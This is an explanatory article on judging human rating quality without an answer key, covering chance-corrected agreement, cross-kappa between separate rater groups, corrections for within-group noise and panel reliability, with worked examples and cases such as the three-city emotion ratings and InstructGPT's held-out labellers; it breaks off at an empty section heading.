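# Measuring rating quality without ground truth: agreement between separate groups of raters

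## Judging ratings when there is no answer key

Much of what researchers know about the quality of AI answers, machine translations and search results comes from people who rate them. When nobody knows the correct answers, researchers can check these ratings using cross-group agreement. Two groups of raters with no members in common rate the same items, and a researcher measures how closely their ratings match.

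In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 475 people judge sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. In a typical item, a user asks why some lakes are green, Gemini answers that phosphorus and nitrogen feed algal blooms, and the rater decides whether the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae" is accurate. Raters could search the web, and on average they got 75.1% of their ratings right.

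Each of the 1,918 sentences had a gold label, meaning a rating that researchers treat as correct in practice. Ground truth is stricter, because it means the correct rating itself, fixed independently of the raters under test. Here the gold label was the majority verdict of three other people with special training in fact-checking. The team looked over some of these verdicts by hand and found them very accurate, but the 75.1% is still a rate of agreement between one group of people and another group that the researchers trusted more.

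### Why the key is missing

Sometimes the correct ratings can be established, but doing so for every item would take too much expert time. For *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts checked the individual facts in AI-written conclusions about medical research. They needed about six minutes per fact, and a third doctor settled their disagreements. At that pace, one expert would need more than 190 hours to check all 1,918 Gemini sentences once. A team in this position can at least have experts make an answer key for a sample.

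In other cases a fact exists, but nobody available can establish it. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) reanalysed a study in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted the same patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They put only 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients into the same class. Each patient either had the disease or did not, but the data contain no better diagnosis to score the neurologists against.

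For some items, there is no fact beyond people's judgement. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, a post on the statistics of human labels from the blog Unofficial Google Data Science, gives the examples of how funny a joke is and whether a photograph of a Lego figure holding a Lego guitar shows a guitar. Ratings of which of two chatbot answers is better often belong in this group too, along with other tasks that have several acceptable answers.

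One item can have all of these problems at once. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, had experts rule on a claim that most states openly see a serious lack of legitimacy in the structure of the UN Security Council. Checking this fully would mean reading the statements of 193 governments, at great expense, and some governments may never have taken a clear position. What counts as "openly" or "serious" would still be a matter of judgement. The experts agreed only modestly on whether claims were factual, and the most senior among them settled the gold labels.

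The reason an answer key is missing affects what agreement between raters can stand in for. If the key is merely expensive to produce, a researcher can test on a sample whether agreement tracks the truth. If nobody can establish the fact, the researcher can't run that test and has to argue for the link instead. If the question is purely one of judgement, agreement may be close to what the researcher wanted in the first place.

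### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is perfectly reliable, because repeating the measurement gives the same result. Its validity, the extent to which it measures what it is meant to measure, is worse. Another scale might give readings that vary but centre on the true weight. Any one of those readings is a poor guide, but the average of ten is a decent one.

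If a scale is always off by two kilos, averaging repeated readings reduces the random variation but leaves the two-kilo error. Similarly, adding raters to a panel (a group whose ratings of an item a researcher combines into one) reduces the effect of individual raters' random mistakes, but doesn't correct a mistake they all make.

How much a constant error matters depends on the use. A person who only wants to know whether a diet is working can ignore the two kilos, and raters who score every answer one point too high still rank the answers correctly. Errors that affect only some items are more serious. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of coders who record "student engagement" by looking for raised hands. These coders can agree almost perfectly and still miss every student who is following closely in silence.

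So highly reliable ratings can still be invalid, but low reliability limits validity, because a rating that would come out differently tomorrow carries little information about the item.

### Agreement beyond chance

Of the two, reliability is the one a researcher can measure without an answer key. The obvious method is to count how often two raters give the same answer for the same item, but this overstates reliability because some matches happen by chance. Suppose two people each roll a die for every picture and answer "guitar" only on a six. According to Unofficial Google Data Science, they will agree 72% of the time without looking at the pictures, because both usually answer "no guitar".

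The correction is simple arithmetic. The counts below come from an invented example in the statistician Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, adapted here so that two raters check 100 sentences for errors.

| | B: error | B: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: error** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **A: no error** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A and B agree on 10 + 70 = 80 of the 100 sentences, so their raw agreement is 0.80. The agreement expected by chance is what they would reach if each rater's totals stayed the same but B's verdicts were independent of A's. B flags 20% of all sentences and passes 80%, so B would flag 4 of the 20 that A flags and pass 64 of the 80 that A passes. Expected agreement is therefore 68 out of 100, or 0.68.

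Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the agreement above this level as a share of the most there could have been:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Chance here is the level of agreement expected if the raters' verdicts were unrelated, even if no one was guessing. In the example, a third rater, C, passes every sentence without reading it. C agrees with A on 80 sentences, as often as B does. But the expected agreement between A and C is also 0.80, so their kappa is 0.

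Studies of ratings often use two statistics related to kappa. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, several types of scale, and items that some raters skipped. The intraclass correlation is used for numerical scores and gives the share of their variance that comes from real differences between items rather than from raters or noise.

### The Landis–Koch scale

How high should kappa be? Most answers go back to a short table in Landis and Koch. They labelled values below 0 "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They also called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, the two neurologists. (Their kappa works out at 0.21 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.30 for those from New Orleans.)

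The table came to be used without its caveat. According to Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, scholarly journals typically came to expect a value above 0.6. Papers still use the table's labels, and *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* describes a kappa of 0.519 as moderate. The labels don't always match the original ranges, however. *NewsBench* applies "moderate" to an alpha of 0.39, which would be "fair" on the original scale.

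Rare categories show most clearly what is wrong with a fixed bar. Bland gives a formula for the kappa of two equally good raters whose mistakes are unrelated. Take raters who are right about 90% of sentences, whether or not the sentence contains an error, and vary only how common errors are:

| Sentences with an error | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.39 |
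| 5% | 82% | 0.25 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.07 |

The raters are equally skilled in every row, but the label for their agreement falls from "substantial" to "slight". To score 0.6, they would have to be right about 89% of the time when half the sentences contain errors, and about 97% of the time when one in twenty does.

The low kappa reflects a real problem with the flags. When one sentence in twenty contains an error, these raters flag 14 sentences in every 100, and fewer than five of those 14 contain an error. Anyone who relies on the flags ought to know that, and the raw agreement of 82% doesn't show it. But it is a mistake to read 0.25 as a measure of the raters' skill, or to compare it with a threshold set for a different mix of items.

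Ratings on subjective tasks often fall below the same threshold, for a different reason. Wong and colleagues cite reliability values between 0.2 and 0.4 for judgements of whether online comments are toxic, and between 0.3 and 0.5 for ratings of user satisfaction. In one large study of emotions in faces, more than 80% of the values were below 0.6. Applying the threshold strictly would discard nearly all of this data, including ratings as good as people can make them. Wong and colleagues argue that the rigid scale has driven researchers to stop reporting reliability at all. They give the examples of ImageNet and SQuAD, two of the most used datasets in machine learning, for which they say reliability was never reported.

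Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, criticise studies in which coders discuss their disagreements until kappa clears the threshold. They describe a relabelling project in which experts judged whether texts were factually consistent. Kappa rose from 0.486 to 0.851 after the experts discussed the items they disagreed on. The final labels may well be better, but the second kappa no longer measures agreement between independent judgments, so we cannot use it to estimate how often two new experts would agree. The medical experts in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* discussed their disagreements and then rated new material, on which kappa was higher by roughly 0.11 to 0.17. This result is more informative because it is evidence that they had come to apply the guidelines more alike, though they could also have come to share a misreading of them.

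### What researchers use instead

Researchers often recover some ground truth by mixing a few questions with known answers into the ordinary work and checking how each rater does on them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions need highly certain answers and must look like all the others. They tested the second point on 90 people choosing the better of two AI answers. Some planted questions were ordinary-looking pairs with a clear winner, and others explicitly told the rater what to do, such as select the first option. Raters who got every planted question right did better on the ordinary work than raters who missed any, and the gap was wider with the ordinary-looking questions. A rater can easily spot an explicit instruction and follow it while paying little attention to anything else.

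Known-answer items are limited because questions with certain answers tend to be easy. A good score shows that a rater is paying attention and trying, but it is weaker evidence of how well they rate hard items. In the Gemini study, the crowd's majority vote matched the gold label on 80.6% of all sentences, but on only 71.3% of the 280 for which an AI fact-checker's confidence was lowest. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) also notes that known-answer items may not be applicable to open-ended tasks such as writing content, where researchers check the results by hand instead.

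Scoring each rater against the majority avoids the cost of planted questions, but it treats the majority's answer as correct even when it is wrong. If most raters believe the same plausible falsehood, a rater who looked up the right answer is marked wrong. Jain and colleagues' figures suggest how often this could happen. The majority vote differed from the gold label on about one sentence in five, and a rater who gave the gold answer on any of those would have counted as wrong. Wong and colleagues list accuracy against consensus among the "misguided" measures that replaced reliability statistics. They also object to accuracy against supposed ground truth, because it doesn't correct for chance and because nobody can score 100% against unreliable gold labels.

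The remaining substitute is chance-corrected agreement within one pool of raters. It doesn't require naming a correct answer, and it is probably the most defensible of these substitutes. But ratings can be consistent without being accurate. People who live in the same city, or who learned the task from the same guidelines, may agree because they see what is there or because they share habits.

Wong and colleagues found that raters can agree with others in their own group but not with raters elsewhere. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labelled the emotions on faces in the same videos, using the same template. For "contentment", kappa was 0.64 among the Kuala Lumpur raters, high enough to pass the usual threshold, and 0.45 among the Mexico City raters. Between the two cities it was −0.03, which is no better than chance. The Kuala Lumpur raters were agreeing on something that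 the Mexico City raters did not recognise as contentment, and further measurement within Kuala Lumpur could not have revealed this.

The owner of the faulty scale can discover the two-kilo error by stepping on another scale. A second, separate group of raters can provide the same kind of check, even if nobody has established that its ratings are better. Unofficial Google Data Science compares this to measuring the speed of light both from the motion of one of Jupiter's moons and with lasers. The methods have little in common, so getting the same answer from both increases confidence in each. Two groups that make the same errors would also agree, so it matters how separate the groups are.

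In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google (2025) tested whether professional translators judge machine translations better when they can revise an earlier set of error marks. Because ground truth is hard to define for such judgements, they compared ratings from separate groups of translators, with and without the revision step. The groups agreed with each other more when they revised, and the researchers took this as a sign that the ratings had improved.

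## Agreement between two separate groups and how it is computed

To calculate cross-group agreement, a researcher pairs every rating from one group with every rating of the same item from the other, and leaves out pairs within a group. Wong and colleagues call this agreement cross-replication reliability because they see the second group as a replication of the original experiment.

Suppose everyone on a team that checks AI-written summaries counts a missing detail as an error. If one member rates the same summaries twice, a month apart, most of her verdicts will probably match, which is one rater's consistency over time. Any two members will also tend to match each other, which is within-group agreement. But a separate team that allows summaries to leave things out would reach different verdicts on many of them, so cross-group agreement would be low. The researcher would learn that the verdicts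 depend on who gives them, but not which team has the better rule.

Accuracy against gold labels differs from cross-group agreement because the researcher treats one set of ratings as correct. Cross-group agreement treats both groups equally, and swapping them doesn't change the result. Gold labels can also depend on the ratings being tested. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), an evaluation of AI coding agents, two people graded each piece of work, and a third annotator set the reference grade after reading both people's scores and reasons. A reference grade that draws on two people's scores will tend to match them, so *Trace2Eval* rightly reports the agreement between the two people separately from agreement with the reference grades.

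Many evaluations report only agreement within one group. For *KnowVis* (2026), a test of image generators, three people rated each image, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 before anyone reviewed the disagreements. The raters had trained on the same examples and borderline cases, and each had passed a test against reference ratings. A researcher would need raters who had trained separately to tell how much of the 0.72 comes from the shared training.

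### Cross-kappa

The coefficient that Wong and colleagues use is cross-kappa, an extension of Cohen's kappa. It is easiest to write in terms of disagreement:

κₓ = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For each item, the observed disagreement is the share of rating pairs that differ, where each pair has one rating from each group. These shares are averaged over all items. The expected disagreement is the share that differ when every rating from one group is paired with every rating from the other, including ratings of different items. This is how much the groups would be expected to disagree if the ratings had nothing to do with the items.

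In symbols, with n items, R ratings of each item from group X and S from group Y:

observed = (1 / nRS) Σᵢ Σᵣ Σₛ D(xᵣᵢ, yₛᵢ)

expected = (1 / n²RS) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σᵣ Σₛ D(xᵣᵢ, yₛⱼ)

Here xᵣᵢ is rater r's rating of item i in group X, and yₛⱼ is rater s's rating of item j in group Y. For categorical ratings, D is 0 if two ratings match and 1 if they differ. For numerical scores, Wong and colleagues use the squared difference, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

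In this invented example, two groups of two raters check four sentences for errors:

| Sentence | X1 | X2 | Y1 | Y2 | Cross-group pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | error | error | error | error | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | error | fine | error | fine | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | fine | fine | error | error | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | fine | fine | fine | fine | 0 of 4 |

On sentence 2, X1 matches Y1 and X2 matches Y2, but the other two pairs differ. Across all four sentences, 6 of the 16 pairs differ, so the observed disagreement is 6/16 = 0.375.

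Group X answered "error" in 3 of its 8 ratings, and group Y in 5 of its 8. Pairing every rating in X with every rating in Y gives 64 pairs. In 3 × 3 = 9 of them, X has "error" and Y has "fine". In 5 × 5 = 25, it is the other way round. The expected disagreement is therefore 34/64, or about 0.53, and

κₓ = 1 − 0.375 / 0.53 ≈ 0.29

For yes-or-no ratings, each group's totals are enough to compute the expected disagreement. Listing every pair of ratings between the groups would be slow in a large study, because 10,000 items with two raters per group produce 400 million pairs.

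If each group has a single rater and the ratings are categories, cross-kappa is Cohen's kappa. Wong and colleagues give items with more ratings more weight in the observed disagreement. Unofficial Google Data Science recommends estimating the precision of the result by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the coefficient on many random resamples of the data and looking at how much it varies.

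The idea behind cross-kappa is older than the work of Wong and colleagues, who presented it as new. *Agreement Between Two Independent Groups of Raters* (Vanbelle and Albert, 2009) describes a coefficient that Schouten published in 1982. Schouten averaged the observed agreement across all pairs of raters from different groups, did the same for the chance agreement, and put the two averages into the formula for kappa. When no ratings are missing, this gives the same result as cross-kappa.

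*GRASP* (2023), a framework for analysing disagreement between groups of raters, describes cross-kappa as similar to Krippendorff's alpha with the pairs taken from separate groups. However, alpha's estimate of chance comes from all the ratings pooled together, whereas cross-kappa's comes from each group's own totals. Wong and colleagues chose separate totals because two populations may well use a category at different rates. In the example, half of the pooled ratings are "error", so pooling would make the expected disagreement 0.5 and the coefficient 0.25 instead of 0.29.

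### Correcting for noise within the groups

A low cross-kappa can mean that two groups see the items differently, or that the raters in each group are erratic and would agree poorly with anyone. The psychologist Charles Spearman dealt with the same problem in 1904, when he wanted to know how strongly two traits were related but had only unreliable measurements of each.

Treat each rating as a stable part, which is the average that a very large number of raters from the group would give, plus random error. If the errors in the two groups are unrelated, they don't make the groups' ratings rise and fall together. But they do add variation to each set of ratings, and this dilutes the correlation between them. Reliability is the stable part's share of the variance, so the dilution works out as

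observed correlation = correlation of stable parts × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Spearman's correction for attenuation reverses this, by dividing the observed correlation by the square root. Wong and colleagues put cross-kappa in place of the correlation and within-group agreement in place of reliability:

normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(agreement within X × agreement within Y)

The bottom of the fraction is the geometric mean of the two within-group figures. In the example, each group's two raters differ on one sentence in four, against an expected disagreement of 0.5, so kappa within each group is 0.5. Normalised cross-group agreement is then 0.29 / 0.5, or about 0.59. (Nobody should draw conclusions from four sentences, but the arithmetic is the same for four thousand.)

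Since the stable parts of the two groups' ratings can't correlate above 1, the geometric mean of the within-group agreements is also a ceiling on the raw agreement between the groups. Two groups with within-group agreement of 0.9 and 0.1 can reach at most 0.3 with each other, even if their long-run averages match perfectly. Wong and colleagues state a looser ceiling, the larger of the two within-group figures, which would be 0.9 here.

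For yes-or-no ratings, the tighter ceiling follows from Vanbelle and Albert's equations. Let p be the share of all of a group's ratings that are "error". Let σ be the standard deviation, from item to item, of the share of its raters who answer "error", and let ρ be the correlation between the two groups' shares. Then, in the whole population of items and raters,

κₓ = 2ρσₓσᵧ / [pₓ(1 − pᵧ) + pᵧ(1 − pₓ)]

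and agreement within a group is σ² / p(1 − p). The bottom of the first fraction is never smaller than 2√[pₓ(1 − pₓ)pᵧ(1 − pᵧ)], which means that κₓ is never larger than ρ times the geometric mean of the within-group figures. It reaches that value only when pₓ = pᵧ, that is, when the groups flag errors equally often.

A difference in strictness between the groups lowers cross-kappa, and normalising doesn't correct for this. Suppose every rater in group X flags the same 20% of sentences, and every rater in group Y flags those sentences and another 20%. The groups differ only in strictness. The observed disagreement is 0.20 and the expected disagreement is 0.44, so cross-kappa is 0.55. The normalised value is also 0.55 because each group is unanimous.

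The problem is worse when the gap in strictness is large. In *Characterising divergence between heuristic and language-model ratings of mobile user interface quality* (2026), two automated raters scored 15,000 app screens and differed by a large, consistent amount on usability. Their scores were also only weakly correlated, so the gap did not fully explain their disagreement. The paper recommends reporting kappa with the constant gap removed alongside ordinary kappa. Unofficial Google Data Science describes another solution, a statistical model that estimates each rater's leniency, each group's average level, and how strongly the groups' ratings of the items correlate.

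Vanbelle and Albert correct for noise slightly differently, by counting two groups as agreeing perfectly if, for every item, the same share of each group would choose each answer. If half of each group flags a sentence, the groups agree perfectly about it, even though many individual raters disagree. Vanbelle and Albert tried this on 39 medical students and 11 experts, who judged how a new piece of information should change a doctor's view in 34 unclear clinical situations. With partial credit for near misses, agreement between the groups was 0.80, and chance alone would have produced 0.69. Schouten's coefficient divides the difference between these by the difference between chance and perfect agreement (1), and comes to 0.35. But there was so much disagreement inside the groups that they could have reached at most 0.84, and replacing 1 with 0.84 gives 0.72.

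If a hospital plans to ask one student instead of one expert, the relevant number is 0.35, because the hospital will be relying on a single person's answer, noise included. The 0.72 measures how similar the groups are as groups. Agreement between panel averages falls between the two, since averaging removes some of the noise but not all of it.

Spearman's correction requires the two groups' errors to be unrelated, so normalising can't reveal mistakes that both groups share.

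### Three cities

Wong and colleagues' face ratings from Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur cover 38,499 short video clips. For each clip, raters marked which of 30 emotions they saw, or that they were unsure. Each clip had at most two raters per city, and many clips were not shown in all three cities. The dataset contains 3,939,418 judgements because it counts each of the 127,078 times a rater watched a clip as 31 yes-or-no answers.

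According to the dataset's documentation, as reproduced on Gitstar Ranking's *replication dataset* page, only the pools of raters changed. But average pay also differed, from $12 an hour in Mexico City to $14 in Kuala Lumpur and $20 in Budapest, so a difference in ratings between cities isn't necessarily cultural.

Three of the labels show how the measures come apart:

| Label | Cities | Within each city | Across cities | Normalised |
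|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

For sadness, a rater in Mexico City agrees with a rater in Budapest nearly as well as with another rater in Mexico City. Raters in Kuala Lumpur agree about as well with those in the other two cities (cross-kappas of 0.49 and 0.50), so what the raters were responding to wasn't specific to one city.

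Kuala Lumpur's contentment ratings did not agree with those from the other cities. Mexico City and Budapest do agree with each other about contentment (0.27, or 0.85 after normalising), so the label has some meaning outside Kuala Lumpur. Contemplation follows a similar pattern. Kuala Lumpur's raters agreed strongly with one another (0.75), but their agreement with each of the other cities was only 0.04. The coefficients don't show whether Kuala Lumpur's raters understood these words differently, picked up a local habit, or saw something else in the faces.

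The raw figure is most misleading for awe. Cross-kappa between Mexico City and Budapest is only 0.08, but agreement between two raters in the same city is only 0.12, so most of the disagreement is already present within each city. The normalised value of 0.69 suggests that if each city had supplied hundreds of raters instead of two, the cities' average ratings would have been fairly similar. The normalised values are much lower, at 0.21 and 0.28, when these two cities are compared with Kuala Lumpur, where raters agreed more among themselves about awe.

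The 0.69 is unreliable, though, because it is one small number divided by another. If agreement within both cities were 0.15, the normalised value would be 0.54, and if it were 0.09, the value would be 0.91. In the shame ratings, within-group agreement in Mexico City was only 0.02, and the normalised value between Mexico City and Budapest was 2.15, which is impossible for a correlation. Seven of the study's 93 normalised values are above 1. When within-group agreement is close to zero, the sensible conclusion is that the ratings are too noisy to show whether the groups agree.

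For the labels as a whole, the normalised values work as intended. Wong and colleagues also applied Spearman's correction to the clips' average ratings, and the results correlated with normalised cross-kappa at 0.99 across all labels and pairs of cities.

### Negative values

Wong and colleagues are wrong that cross-kappa lies between 0 and 1 in theory and can fall slightly below zero only in small samples. Estimation error may well explain the −0.03 for contentment, as they say.

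Agreement within a group of interchangeable raters can't be negative in the long run, because it depends on the variance across items in the share of raters who say yes, and a variance is never below zero. Agreement between groups can be negative, because its sign depends on ρ, the correlation between the two groups' shares. Suppose two groups judge whether AI answers are a good length. Everyone in group X approves the shorter half of the answers and rejects the rest, while everyone in group Y does the opposite. Every cross-group pair differs, so the observed disagreement is 1. The expected disagreement is 0.5, so κₓ = 1 − 1/0.5 = −1, and more data would not bring it closer to zero.

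A clearly negative figure is therefore meaningful, and the researcher should look for opposed standards or a more mundane cause, such as one group reading the scale upside down. The contentment figure isn't clearly negative. It is the lowest of the study's 93 cross-kappas, and Wong and colleagues give no confidence interval for it. Kuala Lumpur's figure with Budapest is also just below zero, at −0.01, but it adds little evidence because it depends on the same Kuala Lumpur raters. These numbers fit either a true value of zero or a slight opposition between the cities.

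### Choosing the two groups

How the groups differ determines what a researcher can learn from cross-group agreement. The simplest method is to split one pool of raters at random. Apart from chance differences, the two halves will have the same habits and blind spots, so agreement across them should equal agreement within them, and the normalised figure should be about 1. This is a good way to measure reliability but a poor way to find out whether the whole pool has misunderstood the task. Random splits are more useful when the researcher then changes something for one half, such as the guidelines, because a difference that appears afterwards probably comes from the change.

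Comparing groups from different populations can expose assumptions that one population shares, as it did with the three cities. But low agreement is harder to explain when the groups differ in more ways. In *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) analysed a fourth set of ratings of the face videos, from an international pool. Agreement within this pool was 0.13, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 in the three cities, and its agreement with the cities was also low. Inel and colleagues attribute this to the raters' diverse backgrounds. Their paper lists the same platform for the international ratings as for the cities, but according to the dataset's documentation, the international ratings came from a different platform and so aren't a strict replication. Either the raters' backgrounds or the change of platform could have lowered agreement.

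A team can also repeat the task at a later date. Inel and colleagues argue that data collection for AI is too often a one-off, and that teams should run repeated pilots and report agreement both within and across them. They applied this to nine existing datasets. One was WordSim-353, a list of 353 pairs of words that raters score for similarity from 0 to 10. Researchers first collected scores around 2001, and others repeated the task twice roughly twenty years later. Dividing the published cross-group figures by the geometric means of the within-group ones gives:

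| Runs compared | Within each run | Across runs | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two recent runs | 0.57, 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Original and first recent run | 0.59, 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Original and second recent run | 0.59, 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

The recent runs agree about as well as they can, given the noise in their ratings. The original run differs from both, probably partly because some associations have faded. Its raters found "Maradona" and "football", and "Arafat" and "peace", much more similar than the later raters did. A team that reused the original scores today would be relying on these outdated associations. Time may not explain the whole gap, since the later runs also used a different platform and different kinds of raters.

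Repetition can also show that low agreement is a stable feature of a task. In another of the nine datasets, raters sorted 20 clothing reviews by whether they described a problem with size, a problem with fit, or neither. The task ran five times at weekly intervals, with new raters each time. Agreement within the runs ranged from 0.20 to 0.41, and agreement across them was similarly low. One careless batch of raters would not produce this pattern, and Inel and colleagues suspect that the categories were ambiguous. They draw a similar conclusion from five datasets in which people marked which concepts were relevant to news videos. That evidence is weaker because raters could take part in more than one run. Some of the agreement between runs may be people agreeing with themselves, and a strict measure of cross-group agreement would exclude these repeat raters.

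### Crowds and trusted raters

If one group consists of experts or other people the researcher trusts, cross-group agreement is closer to a test of accuracy. Wong and colleagues recommend having trusted raters also rate a random subset of the crowd's items, with at least two trusted ratings per item. The comparison then accounts for disagreement among the trusted raters, unlike a score against gold labels.

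They suggest looking first at agreement within each group. If it is much higher in the crowd, the raters may be colluding or working from guidelines that oversimplify the task. If it is much lower, the guidelines may be too vague, or the crowd may just be more varied. Even if the two figures are similar, each group could be agreeing about different items, so the researcher also needs the cross-group figure. For this design, Wong and colleagues mention an alternative way to normalise the cross-group figure, by dividing it by the agreement among experts alone. If two experts typically reach 0.60 with each other, and a crowd worker reaches 0.45 with an expert, the result is 0.75, meaning that the crowd worker's agreement with an expert is three quarters of what a second expert's would be.

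Unofficial Google Data Science describes an experiment of this type. Two groups of non-experts judged whether hundreds of ads broke a Google policy, one using the existing labelling tools and the other using new ones. Experts rated the same ads and served as the reference group, which stays unchanged while the researcher compares other groups against it. The raters with the old tools agreed with one another more than the experts did, and considerably more than the raters with the new tools did. A researcher who looked only at agreement within each group would have kept the old tools.

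Yet the raters with the new tools were closer to the experts. The difference was small for individual ratings and much larger after normalising. Part of the larger difference comes from dividing by a lower within-group figure, so Google would see the full benefit only by combining many ratings of each ad. The comparison assumes that the experts apply the policy correctly.

One group can also be an AI model acting as a judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compares the average agreement between an AI judge and individual human raters with the average agreement between pairs of human raters. This is fairer than comparing the judge's agreement with the raters' combined verdict to the agreement between two individual raters, because a combined verdict is less noisy than one person's rating.

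### InstructGPT's held-out labellers

A company that trains an AI model on people's preferences has another reason to use a separate group, because the model may have learned the tastes of the particular people the company hired. OpenAI checked for this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The example is old for this field, but it shows how easily readers can take agreement figures as evidence of something they don't measure.

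About 40 contractors provided the training data and most of the ratings. OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its own researchers on which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. The soft cut-off was 75% agreement for both. OpenAI then hired a separate set of "held-out" labellers through the same vendors. These labellers took no screening test and produced none of the training data.

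The training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the held-out labellers did so 77.3% of the time. If each comparison is a choice between two answers, with no ties and neither position favoured, chance agreement is 50% and the figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. These figures measure agreement within each group, so their similarity does not show that the two groups wanted the same things. Both percentages could have been just as high if every held-out labeller had preferred long answers and every training labeller short ones.

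The held-out labellers, like the training labellers, strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, and by similar margins. This is the better evidence of agreement, though it shows only that the groups agreed about which model was better, not how often they would have chosen the same answer to a given prompt.

OpenAI ran another test that comes closer to comparing groups on individual answers. It divided its labellers into five groups, left out each group in turn, and trained a reward model, which predicts the answer a person will prefer, on the choices of the other four. The models predicted the choices of people in the four training groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of the fifth group 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the models had learned little that was peculiar to individual labellers. But all five groups came from one pool and followed instructions written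 by the same researchers, so the test cannot distinguish sound judgements from preferences that came from those instructions.

To measure cross-group agreement directly, OpenAI would need its training labellers and held-out labellers to compare the same pairs of answers. If labellers from different sets agreed about 75% of the time, roughly as often as labellers within each set, there would be little sign that the screening or the months of contact with OpenAI's researchers had changed which answers people chose. A figure near 50% would mean that each set had consistently applied a different standard.

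## Comparing single ratings, panel averages and rankings

OpenAI's two sets of labellers agreed about which model was better, but that is only one kind of agreement. When researchers report that two groups agree, they may mean that the groups' single ratings match, that their panels' combined ratings match, or that both groups rank the systems in the same order. Two groups can agree in one of these ways but not in another.

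Suppose two groups of raters compare answers from systems A and B to 1,000 prompts. One rater from each group judges each pair of answers, and every rater has a 60% chance of picking A's answer, whatever the prompt. The two raters will agree on about 52% of prompts (0.6² + 0.4²), which is the level expected by chance, so kappa will be about 0. But each group will pick A about 600 times, so both will almost certainly conclude that A is better.

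Conversely, when two systems are nearly equal, groups can agree on almost every answer but rank the systems differently. For example, two groups might check 1,000 answers from each system for errors. If one group passes 901 of A's answers and 899 of B's, and the other passes 899 of A's and 901 of B's, they rank the systems in opposite orders, even though they may have disagreed on only four of the 2,000 answers.

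### Panels and the Spearman–Brown formula

Many datasets average several ratings for each item, and most users work only with the averages. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that the reliability of single ratings is the wrong figure to report for such data. They propose k-rater reliability, the chance-corrected agreement between two independent sets of panel ratings, with k raters in each panel. The calculation is the same as for single ratings, except that each panel's combined rating replaces an individual rater's rating.

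Wong and Paritosh compared single ratings with panel averages on WordSim-353, a list of word pairs that raters score for similarity. The published scores are means of 13 ratings. Wong and Paritosh ran the task twice more, with 13 ratings per pair each time. When they drew one rating per pair at random from each run, Krippendorff's alpha between the runs was 0.574. When they used the means of all 13, it was 0.940.

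On the Landis–Koch scale, 0.574 is "moderate" and 0.940 is "almost perfect", although both figures come from the same ratings. The first describes the rating process, and the second describes the averages that researchers use. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both, and they leave open whether these thresholds should apply to panels.

A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910 predicts the gain from averaging. As in Spearman's correction for attenuation, treat each rating as a stable part plus random error. Let V be the variance of the stable part from item to item, and E the variance of the error. The reliability of a single rating is then ρ₁ = V / (V + E). Averaging k raters doesn't change the stable part, but it divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the average is

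ρₖ = V / (V + E/k) = kρ₁ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ₁]

With the WordSim figures, this gives 13 × 0.574 / (1 + 12 × 0.574) ≈ 0.946, close to the 0.940 that Wong and Paritosh measured. Most of the gain comes from the first few raters, as three would already reach 0.80 and five would reach 0.87. Wong and Paritosh also applied the formula to only two ratings per pair from one run, and its predictions closely followed the results that had taken 26 ratings per pair to measure.

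The formula applies to means of numerical scores. Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for majority votes on categories, so a researcher who uses such votes has to collect the panel ratings twice or simulate a second collection by resampling the first.

The formula also helps researchers decide how many raters to hire. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings made by AI models, aimed for a reliability of 0.75, which requires 3(1 − ρ₁)/ρ₁ raters, rounded up. In an existing collection of 11,075 drawings, single creativity ratings had a reliability of 0.39, which would require five raters. But the benchmark's pilot covered only 30 drawings, too few to estimate ρ₁ precisely. The team therefore used the lower end of the plausible range, about 0.21, and collected 12 ratings per drawing. This costs more than twice as much as using five raters, but if ρ₁ were that low, five raters would reach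 a reliability of only 0.57.

### Mistakes that survive averaging

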